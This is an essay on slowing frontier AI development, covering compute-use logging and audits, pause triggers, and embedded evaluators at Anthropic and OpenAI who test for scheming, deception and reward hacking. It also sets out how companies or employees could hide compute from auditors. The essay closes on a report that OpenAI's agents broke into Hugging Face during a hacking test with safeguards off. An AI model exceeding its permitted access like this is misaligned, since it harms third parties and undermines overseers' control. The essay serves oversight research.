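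OpenAI's experience in August 2026 shows that restricting only one model can do very little to slow research overall. On August 7, the company required work with its Astra model to move to more secure systems because the model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI reported that, in the reinforcement learning work it analyzed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% the following week. Allocation to other models rose by 17%, which made up about 85% of the drop, so the total hardly changed. OpenAI had intended the restriction to protect Astra, and it did.

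A pause meant to buy time needs a limit on compute, but a compute limit can't keep untrusted models from building the next generation. That requires restricting their use. A misaligned model can do harm by shaping its successors even if research is slow, and keeping new models out of research for a time gives people a chance to examine them first.

### What number could trigger a pause

The share of code written by AI would make a poor trigger because it is already so high at Anthropic that it can't rise much further, whatever happens to research. The share of AI-led research could give earlier warning, but someone other than the company's own models should rate it. The speed-up of overall progress is closest to what matters, but measuring it takes many months of scores, and by then the acceleration is well under way.

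Anthropic and OpenAI have both written thresholds for faster AI progress into their own rules. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace that is plausibly due in large part to AI. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets a much higher threshold for self-improvement, which is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI would then halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. This is a real trigger for a pause, but AI would advance by a year or two of progress at the 2024 pace during the months needed to confirm the speed-up. Neither threshold is a limit shared across companies, and Kaplan didn't name a level at which companies should stop when he listed the speed-up among the things Anthropic would track.

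Anthropic's August risk report was an early test of its threshold. The company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the gain at less than double. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

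By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

A better rule would specify how to treat uncertainty. METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, with a central estimate just under 2, so a threshold of 2 is crossed if the company uses the upper end but not if it uses the central estimate or the lower end. For a warning sign, the central estimate or a higher, more cautious figure seems right, because waiting for near-certainty would delay the warning too long.

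It would also help to drop the condition that AI must be the cause, because the time left to decide on a pause shrinks just as fast whatever the cause. With the condition in place, a company near the threshold could use Tadepalli's argument to claim that chips were the main cause, and checking that claim would require the kind of evidence companies keep secret.

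## Recording and disclosing what computing power is used for

A company that can prove what its chips are doing can prove that it has slowed down. It can also keep earning money, because chips that no longer train new models can run finished ones for customers. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and a possible lever for pacing it (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The UN's *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) likewise includes the amount and allocation of compute in its list of things that outsiders could verify already or fairly soon.

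Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every form of pacing short of switching the chips off depends on records of how computing power is used. Without them, a company could use unmonitored chips to do what it has agreed not to do. This applies even to rules that don't mention compute. If a company promises to keep a new model out of its research for some months, an auditor has to know that no unmonitored chips are running that model. The auditor therefore has to check that the monitored chips are doing what the company says and that there are no other chips.

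Dean and Larsen turned this idea into a procedure in the proposal for the AI Futures Project that gave the example of 66% and 20%. They published the proposal quickly and say they aren't very confident in any one detail.

### Logging the work

Everything that runs on the company's chips goes into one database, with the type of chip, the time and the number of chip-hours. The other details depend on the kind of work:

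| Kind of work | What else the log records |
|---|---|
| Research and development | The employee responsible, the code and datasets, any jobs or AI agents it started, and the agent that started it |
| External inference | The customer's key or login, the model, the number of tokens, the conversation (unless it is private), and whether the company trains on it |
| Internal inference | The same details for the company's own use of its models, plus any research jobs that the model launched |
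| Monitoring | The owner, the model, the number of tokens, the text (unless it is private), and the work under observation |

Dean and Larsen's sample database includes a research job that used 96,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, along with its user, program and dataset. The links between entries are probably the most useful part. When an AI agent starts a research job by itself, an auditor can follow the links back to the agent, and usually to the conversation in which somebody instructed it.

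### Converting chips to one unit

Companies use several generations of chips from several makers, and an hour on one chip can provide much more computing power than an hour on another. They therefore convert the hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's older H100 chip.

The ratio used to convert between chip types can substantially change the reported share of compute. Suppose a company uses 100 new chips for research and 100 old ones for customers. If a new chip counts as three old ones, research takes 75% of the company's compute, but if it counts as two, research takes only 67%. The company could therefore lower its reported research share by about eight percentage points without moving any work. Dean and Larsen would have companies publish their conversion ratios, so that outsiders could at least redo the calculation.

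No single ratio is right for every kind of work. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that even a count of operations no longer compares chips fairly, because chips differ in what counts as one operation. For instance, an operation on FuriosaAI's RNGD chip does more computation per unit of data than one on an ordinary graphics chip. A company and its auditor could partly correct for this by running the same few jobs on every type of chip and comparing the times.

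### Sorting the work and counting idle chips

AI classifiers and human reviewers then divide the logged work into capabilities work and everything else. Dean and Larsen define capabilities work as any work that makes models even slightly more capable, including work that also improves safety. Most of it is training, experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, and the company's own use of AI to do these things.

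The company also estimates how much of its compute is idle, including spare chips, chips under repair, and chips in new racks not yet in use. An auditor can't ignore these, since idle chips and hidden ones look much the same in a report.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with two versions of the same company. For each version, the entry for customer traffic that the company trains on is their total for capabilities minus the figure for capabilities research alone.

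| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, where the company trains on the traffic | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The share of computing power that counts toward capabilities falls from 66% to 20%. Customers get most of what this frees, which gives them about two and a half times as much as before. A company whose customers already want more than it can supply might well earn more in the short run, but it would wait longer for income from its next model.

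### Publishing the figures and auditing them

Dean and Larsen suggest a public report every two weeks. It would state how the company allocated its computing power, explain the company's method, estimate the error and list any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category. The company would draw these at random, with bigger projects more likely to be chosen.

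A sample of this size is quite powerful. If a fraction *f* of the compute in that category really belongs under capabilities, the chance that all 30 draws miss it is about:

(1 − *f*)^30

When *f* is 10%, a single report has a 4% chance of missing the misplaced work. When *f* is 5%, that chance is 21%, but the chance that four reports in a row all miss it is about 0.2%. These figures assume that the sample is drawn honestly and that readers can recognize capabilities research from the company's description. The second assumption may be the weaker one.

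Publication alone isn't enough, because outsiders often can't verify what companies publish. *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims that 12 AI developers had made in public documents, and found that outsiders could directly verify only 21% of them from the information published with them. The wording was often ambiguous, or the developer hadn't explained how it ran a test. Dean and Larsen therefore want a third party to verify each disclosure. They also want companies to publish through a channel that carries penalties for false reports. Companies would begin with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and move to financial disclosures as soon as possible. Chief executives who could be liable for a wrong number would have a strong reason to check it before publishing.

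The AI Futures Project thinks auditors with deep access to the company, backed by government enforcement, should be enough for a domestic slowdown. An agreement between rival countries would need evidence from the hardware itself. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, showed that the electric current a chip draws can reveal training that its operator has declared as something else. The monitor needs only recordings of permitted work to compare against, but it can fail if the operator tampers with those recordings. Such tools aren't ready for use. The blogger David (in Somerville) noted in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (December 2026) that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down, and that verification tools would let them switch back on.

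### Where the figures can go wrong

Much research improves both safety and capabilities. For example, a study of why models cheat on tests may also help make them better at the tests. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define the boundary crisply, but they think its exact position isn't very important so long as nothing outside the capabilities category could give capabilities a large boost. That condition makes sense for verifying a slowdown, but safety researchers' mixed projects would have to compete with training runs for a small allowance. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn about this kind of problem and propose seven principles intended to make the accounts hard to game without discouraging companies from reducing risk.

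Even an accurate record of what compute was used for doesn't show how productive that use was. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* notes that training models to reason often raises capabilities more per unit of compute than other work done after pretraining. A company that had to cut its research compute by two thirds would keep the most productive third, so its progress would slow by less than two thirds.

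Rented chips are a bigger problem for the auditor's second job, ruling out hidden compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that some developers rent most of the computing power they use. There is also plenty of compute outside the leading labs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Adding Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta probably still left the total under half. An auditor who looks only at a company's own data centers would miss any compute it uses elsewhere. Invoices from cloud providers would show what the company rents directly, but may not show work that a partner does on its behalf.

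Dean and Larsen count using outside compute and misclassifying research among the failures that worry them most, partly because both can happen without anyone intending to deceive. They recommend that each report state explicitly that the company is doing neither. Employees could also hide work from their managers, in which case an honest chief executive would sign a false report.

When a company trains on its customers' conversations, the compute that produced those conversations also helps build the next model. Dean and Larsen therefore count that traffic as capabilities compute. Under the AI Futures Project's stricter earlier proposal, companies would agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside. The stricter rule seems better for a real pause, because a small amount of very useful data can be worth far more than the chip-hours used to produce it.

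Some customers require that the company keep no record of their conversations. The company can still log whose API key was used, which model answered and how many tokens it processed, but not what the conversation was about. An auditor can then confirm that the traffic existed but can't be sure that it was ordinary business. Payment records would help, since genuine customers normally pay.

### What the 6% error figure means

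Dean and Larsen do not think their basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under a limit has much more reason to cheat than one that only publishes statistics. They argue that additional audit measures could limit the error in a disclosed allocation to about 6%, even with that stronger incentive to cheat. This estimate comes from their analysis of how a company might evade the scheme and how well an auditor could respond, not from a trial audit.

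A 6% error matters more when the reported share is small. If the error is 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported using 66% on capabilities might be using 72%, which hardly matters. If it reported 20%, the true figure could be 26%, or 1.3 times as much. If it reported 5% under a 5% limit, it could be using 11%, more than twice what the rule allows. In dollar terms, 6% of Anthropic's compute spending in a recent quarter was about $600 million, based on figures from Epoch AI's Josh You, which is more than the company spent on compute in all of 2023.

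### Turning the records into limits

The simplest and strictest limit the AI Futures Project proposed in August 2026 requires all compute to serve customers or stay idle. Because no research is allowed on the chips, nobody has to decide which research is about safety. The auditor only has to confirm that every busy chip is serving a real customer and that there are no undisclosed chips, which removes several of the sources of error above. But the rule also stops any safety research that needs chips, which is a serious drawback if the purpose of a pause is to do more of that research.

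The group's longer-term option sets two minimums, for example 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes, which leaves at most 5% for everything else. Requiring publication avoids the difficult job of separating safety research from capabilities research, because a company that used this compute to make its models more capable would pay the full cost and share the benefit with all its competitors.

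The weakness is that the most relevant safety research often uses the company's real models and production code, which it doesn't want to publish. The AI Futures Project would start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies spent all of it on capabilities. Companies would publish their results and nearly all of their code, with exceptions for details such as a model's architecture, and researchers could ask the auditors for more. The minimum would rise toward 25% only once the arrangement was producing a lot of safety work and little else.

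To model the effects, the group assumed that the two minimums take effect when AI can fully automate software engineering. It also assumed that the published safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, which brings the effective share for capabilities to 10%. Tadepalli used Greenblatt's formula, by which cutting that share from 66% to 10% would slow algorithmic progress to about 43% of its former pace if total compute and labor stayed the same.

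In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay from a constant share comes mostly at relatively low capability levels. The group would prefer more of it to come at higher levels, because time is worth more once AI systems are good enough to help with safety research. Dean and Larsen later estimated that a 15% cap on capabilities compute, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion (the very fast progress that could follow when AI takes over AI research) by about a year. They think a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up something more durable.

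A percentage limit also loosens as companies buy more chips. You found that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year. If its computing power grew at the same rate, a company that cut capabilities research from 66% to 20% of its compute would be back to its original amount of research compute in about ten months, though it would still have far less than without the cut. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* instead recommends a hard cap on a company's total research compute, and describes a six-month pause on training runs as unattractive by itself. Whichever kind of limit governments choose, companies should publish total chip-hours as well as percentages.

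In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute went into developing 36 pretraining improvements used by Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and concluded that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. If so, the 43% above overstates the limit's effect. However, among improvements that took significant compute, the amount needed doubled every year, so a fixed cap might become more effective over time. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge such caps about as good as waiting periods for new models, or slightly better, and would ideally use both.

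Economists have also asked who should give up the compute that safety research needs. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking it from customers with taking it from capabilities research. Only taking it from capabilities research delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers longer to prepare for each one but makes customers wait for better models. In Gan's baseline, taking compute from customers, mostly early on, cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The best rule that also reduced capabilities research did at most one percentage point better.

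Gan's model includes a deadline by which every new capability must arrive, so it can't show what a longer pause would achieve, even though the result looks like an argument against slowing capabilities research. The result also suggests that the AI Futures Project's allocation of 70% of compute to customers is more a political and commercial choice than a safety one, since some of that compute might do more good in safety research.

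None of these limits has to take effect immediately. IFP, a policy research group, proposes setting thresholds for the kinds of automated AI research that could pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move resources from that research to serving customers or making further automation safer. The company would need to be keeping reliable records before then, or nobody could tell whether it had moved any resources.

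### Anthropic's own figures

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how it divided its research compute in the week of July 13 to 20. Safety work took about 6% and research driven by AI about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic also discussed how such figures could support limits, such as a share of compute reserved for safety or a cap on the share available to AI research agents.

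These are shares of research and development compute, so they can't be compared directly with the AI Futures Project's 25%, which is a share of all compute. Dean and Larsen's example allows a rough conversion. Without pacing, their imaginary company uses 4% of its compute on other research and 64% on capabilities research, so other research takes 5.9% of the research total, almost exactly Anthropic's figure. If Anthropic's overall allocation resembled the example, its safety work would use about 4% of all its compute. Apart from the duty to publish, a 5% minimum would then require only slightly more than Anthropic already does, while a 25% minimum would require about six times as much.

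A company may put considerable effort into safety research even if that research uses a low share of its compute. Anthropic pointed out that safety research usually needs much less computing power than frontier training, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reported. For example, a team that reads models' reasoning for signs of deception may need many skilled people but few chips. This is a fair defense of the 6% share, but it is also a reason to doubt that requiring a high minimum share would produce a matching amount of useful safety work.

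The figures also cover only one week, so a large training run that began or ended then could have changed the shares considerably. Anthropic expects the shares to shift if companies coordinate on pacing. It plans to have outside evaluators monitor them, but until that happens they rest on Anthropic's own classification.

### What companies could log now

The best reason to begin logging well before any pause is that a company can't prove it has slowed down without a record of its earlier pace. Companies charge many customers by the token and schedule research jobs on shared chips, so they probably have much of the raw data already. The first details to add are those that nobody could reconstruct later, such as which agent launched a job and which customer conversations ended up in training data. Companies could also ask their cloud providers for matching usage records.

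The AI Futures Project would go further and have companies and the government pilot a rule now that reserves a minimum of 5% to 20% of computing power for safety research, because the publication rules will take some trial and error. The pilot would also give auditors practice while companies still have little to gain by deceiving them.

The cost of recording and disclosing compute use looks small next to the cost of the chips. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reported that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used $400,000 worth of AI tokens, which OpenAI paid for. If an audit every two weeks used as much, the tokens would cost about $10 million a year, or less than 0.03% of what Anthropic was spending on compute in late 2026. Salaries and logging software would add to that, but a frontier company could afford even ten times as much.

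Companies may worry more about their rivals, who could learn from the published figures when a company was doing a big training run or how much it was devoting to research. The AI Futures Project doubts that companies will share this information unilaterally, because it isn't in their competitive interest. Lifland thinks public disclosure is desirable but less necessary than verification, so a company could begin by showing its records only to an auditor.

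## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

When a company claims to have slowed down, its rivals won't take its own staff's word for it, so an outsider has to check its records. An embedded evaluator does this from inside the company, with access like an employee's. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The two companies have since kept these promises to very different degrees.

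### How the job differs from a test before release

Outside testing used to mean a short look at a nearly finished model. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups try early versions of its models before release, using their own methods, but they often had little time. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*, METR complained in 2025 about how little time it had to test o3 and o4-mini, and wrote that testing before release was not enough by itself to manage the risk.

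More time would not have solved the problem, since a company may already be using the model internally by the time of the test, and the model may recognize the test. Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, points out that the danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of a model. Testing the model doesn't reveal these procedures. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that a test of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

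Amodei wants embedded evaluators to verify that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, to report incidents, and to help assess the training process as well as the finished model. To do this, they need to see unreleased models and internal logs, question the engineers, and publish what they find. They also need some protection against being removed for unwelcome findings, which is the weakest part of current arrangements.

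### Why a pacing commitment depends on them

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable. Suppose two companies agree to stop a certain kind of training. Each needs to know that the other has stopped, but the evidence is in the training logs, the records each least wants the other to read. An evaluator can read the logs and tell the rival only whether the company complied.

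The same arrangement could strengthen Anthropic's conditional promise to match its rivals' safeguards, because METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI and could in principle compare the two. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that one measure under discussion would bar evaluators from working at two companies at once. That would protect trade secrets but prevent the people best placed to compare two companies from doing so.

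Inside access has already been useful to the public, who learned through METR that Anthropic made less confident claims in its private August risk report than in the public one.

### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's terms

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. A month later, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers pilots with four organizations.

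| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Length | Ongoing, according to Amodei's commitment | Four months for Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce |
| Access | Internal tools and systems, with company equipment and workspace | A scope agreed separately with each assessor |
| Control over reports | No veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
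| Redactions | Narrow redactions of sensitive information | Redactions of confidential information |

METR has nearly the same access at Anthropic as the company's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

At OpenAI, METR will look for misaligned behavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a further test of OpenAI's monitors. Transluce will review OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. A six-person team from Apollo Research will look for signs that models work covertly against their developers.

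Unlike the other organizations, Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, produces findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this looked a lot like contract work, though he was glad OpenAI was getting the help. He considered all four organizations good choices but concluded that the program does not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access.

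Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Many safety researchers said the program fell far short of the promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

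Of the restrictions on Transluce, the ban on publishing results about internal-only models would matter most in a pause. A company that broke a pause would presumably use a model it hadn't released, so the public wouldn't hear about it from Transluce. The complete findings do go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is a useful safeguard against executives who ignore bad news, but rivals can't rely on it.

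Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This is a fair protection against rumor and misunderstanding, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the most revealing kind of evidence, since an engineer may know about a project that isn't in the logs. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limited its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes these "meta-transparency" rights as essential to the pilot.

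Delays in publishing findings are easier to defend. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This makes sense for a security hole that an attacker could use, but little sense for a broken promise to stop training, because the company could use the delay to finish the run.

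The companies also keep control over the evaluators. Transluce's embedded staff need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a legal duty to host outside evaluators.

### Other companies and the White House Accord

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a one-month pilot assessment inside Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. It is the best-documented inside assessment at the last two. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, so that METR could assess the risk from misaligned agents working inside the company. METR also names Amazon, but not xAI, among the companies with which it has piloted such assessments. The pilot shows that a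 company can admit outside evaluators for a month without disaster, but a pause would need evaluators who stay on.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is less demanding than Amodei's proposal. As Anthropic describes it, the companies that signed pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That could mean a team with desks and logins or a firm that tests each model for a week. Amodei thinks the steps in the Accord are similar to his own. Mowshowitz found it plausible that OpenAI's pilots satisfy the Accord, even though they don't satisfy Altman's pledge, which suggests the Accord leaves companies a lot of room. Amodei has since proposed requiring embedded evaluators by law.

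### What METR could and could not publish about Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research is the best test so far of whether a company will let an evaluator publish the evidence behind its conclusions. METR freely stated its main conclusions, including that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. But Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

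METR had negotiated the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had used its power to redact, and whether any finding depended heavily on what was missing. A table in the METR assessment lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, and notes in the text cover the rest. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

Readers can still repeat the estimate for released models from public test scores, see how much it changes under other assumptions, and identify which conclusions rest on redacted evidence. They can't check METR's guess about how much of the acceleration was due to AI. This matters because METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Another expert with the same evidence might have reached a different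 conclusion.

Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could accelerate other AI developers. This concern is hard to dismiss, because publishing evidence that shows how to do AI research twice as fast would work against pacing. But the same reason could justify redacting almost anything interesting about a frontier company, and in this assessment Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. The assessment began in August, two months before Anthropic announced its new terms, so later reports will be a better test of whether redactions have become narrow.

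A company's formal rights over a review are a poor guide to how much it removes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, but Anthropic redacted nothing. However, a company will want to remove more when an evaluator sees more, and they had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report, which probably contained fewer secrets than METR saw in its larger investigation.

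One remedy is to let a second group of experts, who could work for a government or another evaluator, read the full version and report whether they agree. The public still wouldn't see the evidence, but would no longer depend on one team's reading of it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises the more basic objection that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. A second team would help catch errors, but it wouldn't give other researchers anything to build on.

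### What bank examiners suggest

Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside large banks as a precedent. American regulators have kept resident examiners at the biggest banks for decades, with mixed results.

The encouraging evidence is about supervision in general. In a 2020 study, the economists Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more attention from supervisors, with similar banks that rank lower by size in other districts. The closely watched banks held less risky loans and were less volatile, but were no less profitable and grew no more slowly. If AI supervision worked the same way, it would do little harm to companies' profits or growth.

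Placing examiners inside a company hasn't always prevented major failures. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when one of the bank's units lost more than $6 billion on derivatives. Senate investigators found that the bank had withheld information from the regulator and that the regulator had failed to follow up when the unit repeatedly broke its own risk limits. Anthropic has given access to six people from METR, far fewer than the regulator had at JPMorgan.

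Examiners can also grow too close to the bank. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review what had gone wrong with its supervision. His 2009 report described supervisors who were too deferential to banks and staff who were afraid to speak up. An examiner who works beside friendly, clever people all day will tend to see their point of view, and this seems at least as likely at an AI company whose staff talk constantly about safety.

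Even a good examiner may not be able to get problems fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Supervisors had noticed many of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them in time.

A bank can't legally turn its examiners away, and lying to them is a crime. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that comparing METR to bank examiners is therefore badly misleading, because Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. Gyges is right about authority, but METR can publish its findings, while bank examiners generally have to keep theirs secret. Publicity is the only penalty an AI evaluator can impose, so redactions weaken an evaluator more than they would weaken a bank regulator, which can order a change.

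Banking offers some rules worth copying. Regulators rotate lead examiners, and senior examiners have to wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors already include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Rotation will be harder to copy because few people have the necessary skills.

### Money, friends and the choice of referee

Bot Mutiny reported that METR took no payment from Anthropic for the acceleration assessment, though it accepted free tokens. Transluce is also taking no payment from OpenAI, which will cover computing costs. Working without a fee avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, in which an auditor goes easy on a client to keep the fee.

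Evaluators can depend on a company without taking its money. Anthropic's criteria exclude anyone who holds equity in the company or depends on it financially or operationally. METR uses the access and tokens it gets from AI companies for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations, so a company that cut METR off would damage much of its other work. It would be better for a common fund to buy the tokens, with every frontier company paying in and none able to withdraw its share after a bad report.

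Gyges also objects to METR's social ties with AI company employees. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong ties to these employees, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks many METR employees would have to step aside under the rules for financial auditors, since an accountant who had dated or lived with the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

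METR's record is the best evidence that outside evaluators can stay independent while working inside a company. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The reviewers found that a staff survey provided little evidence, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. In November, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed a warning threshold, contrary to the company's view. However, METR agreed both times that the risk of catastrophe was low, so nobody yet knows what would happen if it told Anthropic that a valuable model was too dangerous to use.

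The objection that companies choose their own evaluators is harder to answer. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this, and even if every evaluator they choose is honest, they can pass over one they expect to be troublesome. Using several evaluators helps, because a company would have trouble explaining why it dropped one after a critical report. Anthropic is in early talks with more organizations, including Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents hacked. It would be better for someone else to choose the evaluators, which probably requires legislation.

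Few outside evaluators are available. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and other independent groups feel "woefully under-resourced" for the scale and pace of AI development. METR's acceleration assessment took about two and a half full-time people 11 weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks, to answer one main question at one company. Repeating it four times a year at five companies would take 550 person-weeks, enough to keep about 12 people busy. That is manageable, but a pause would raise several such questions at once. Expertise and repeatable tests also matter alongside access, said Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

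Companies worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. Reuters reported that the companies had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, which would make it hard for an evaluator to talk frankly with a worried engineer. An organization that knows the secrets of several frontier companies is also an attractive target for theft. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. Keeping sensitive evidence on the company's own machines, as the on-site arrangements allow, reduces this risk.

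### What evaluators would have to certify during a pause

During a pause, an evaluator would have to issue a short statement at regular intervals, perhaps every two weeks. It would need to cover at least these points:

- The company has run no training of the kinds that the pause forbids, including reinforcement learning on existing models if the agreement covers it.
- The evaluators have accounted for the company's chips, or have relied on a compute audit that did.
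- The company is using its internal models only as the agreement allows, and no model under a waiting period is helping with research.
- The evaluators received everything they asked for, apart from a published list of refusals.

These are mostly questions of fact. An evaluator with full access to logs, code and staff could answer them with reasonable confidence, although a determined company might still hide work elsewhere.

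Certifying that it is safe to resume would be much harder. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims a developer must be able to make to continue safely: training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, strong tests found no tendency to do so, the model never attempted it during internal use, and monitors would detect reasoning about it. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI will examine all four. The claims cover scheming but not misuse, so a full certificate would need to cover more.

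Cotra doubts that the science is ready for this. She argues that talk of verifying and auditing is premature because companies don't make standardized safety claims and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Her objection is strong against certifying safety but much weaker against certifying that training has stopped. An agreement that relied on evaluators should keep the two separate, so that doubts about the first don't discredit the second.

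Evaluators' terms would also have to change so that they could report on internal-only models and announce a violation immediately. Issuing statements on a fixed schedule would partly protect them against the threat of removal. If a company expelled its evaluators, the next statement would not appear, and its rivals would know within two weeks that something was wrong.

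## Monitoring AI agents and reporting incidents

An evaluator inside an AI company depends largely on the company's own records of what its AI agents have done. If those records have gaps, nobody can be sure that the agents have stopped forbidden work. A company also can't pause reliably unless it can find and shut down every copy of a model. OpenAI had both problems in the summer of 2026, and the public found out because OpenAI's agents had broken into another company.

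### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a practice program through a specified flaw and bring back a hidden code as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but it had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have been unsolvable.

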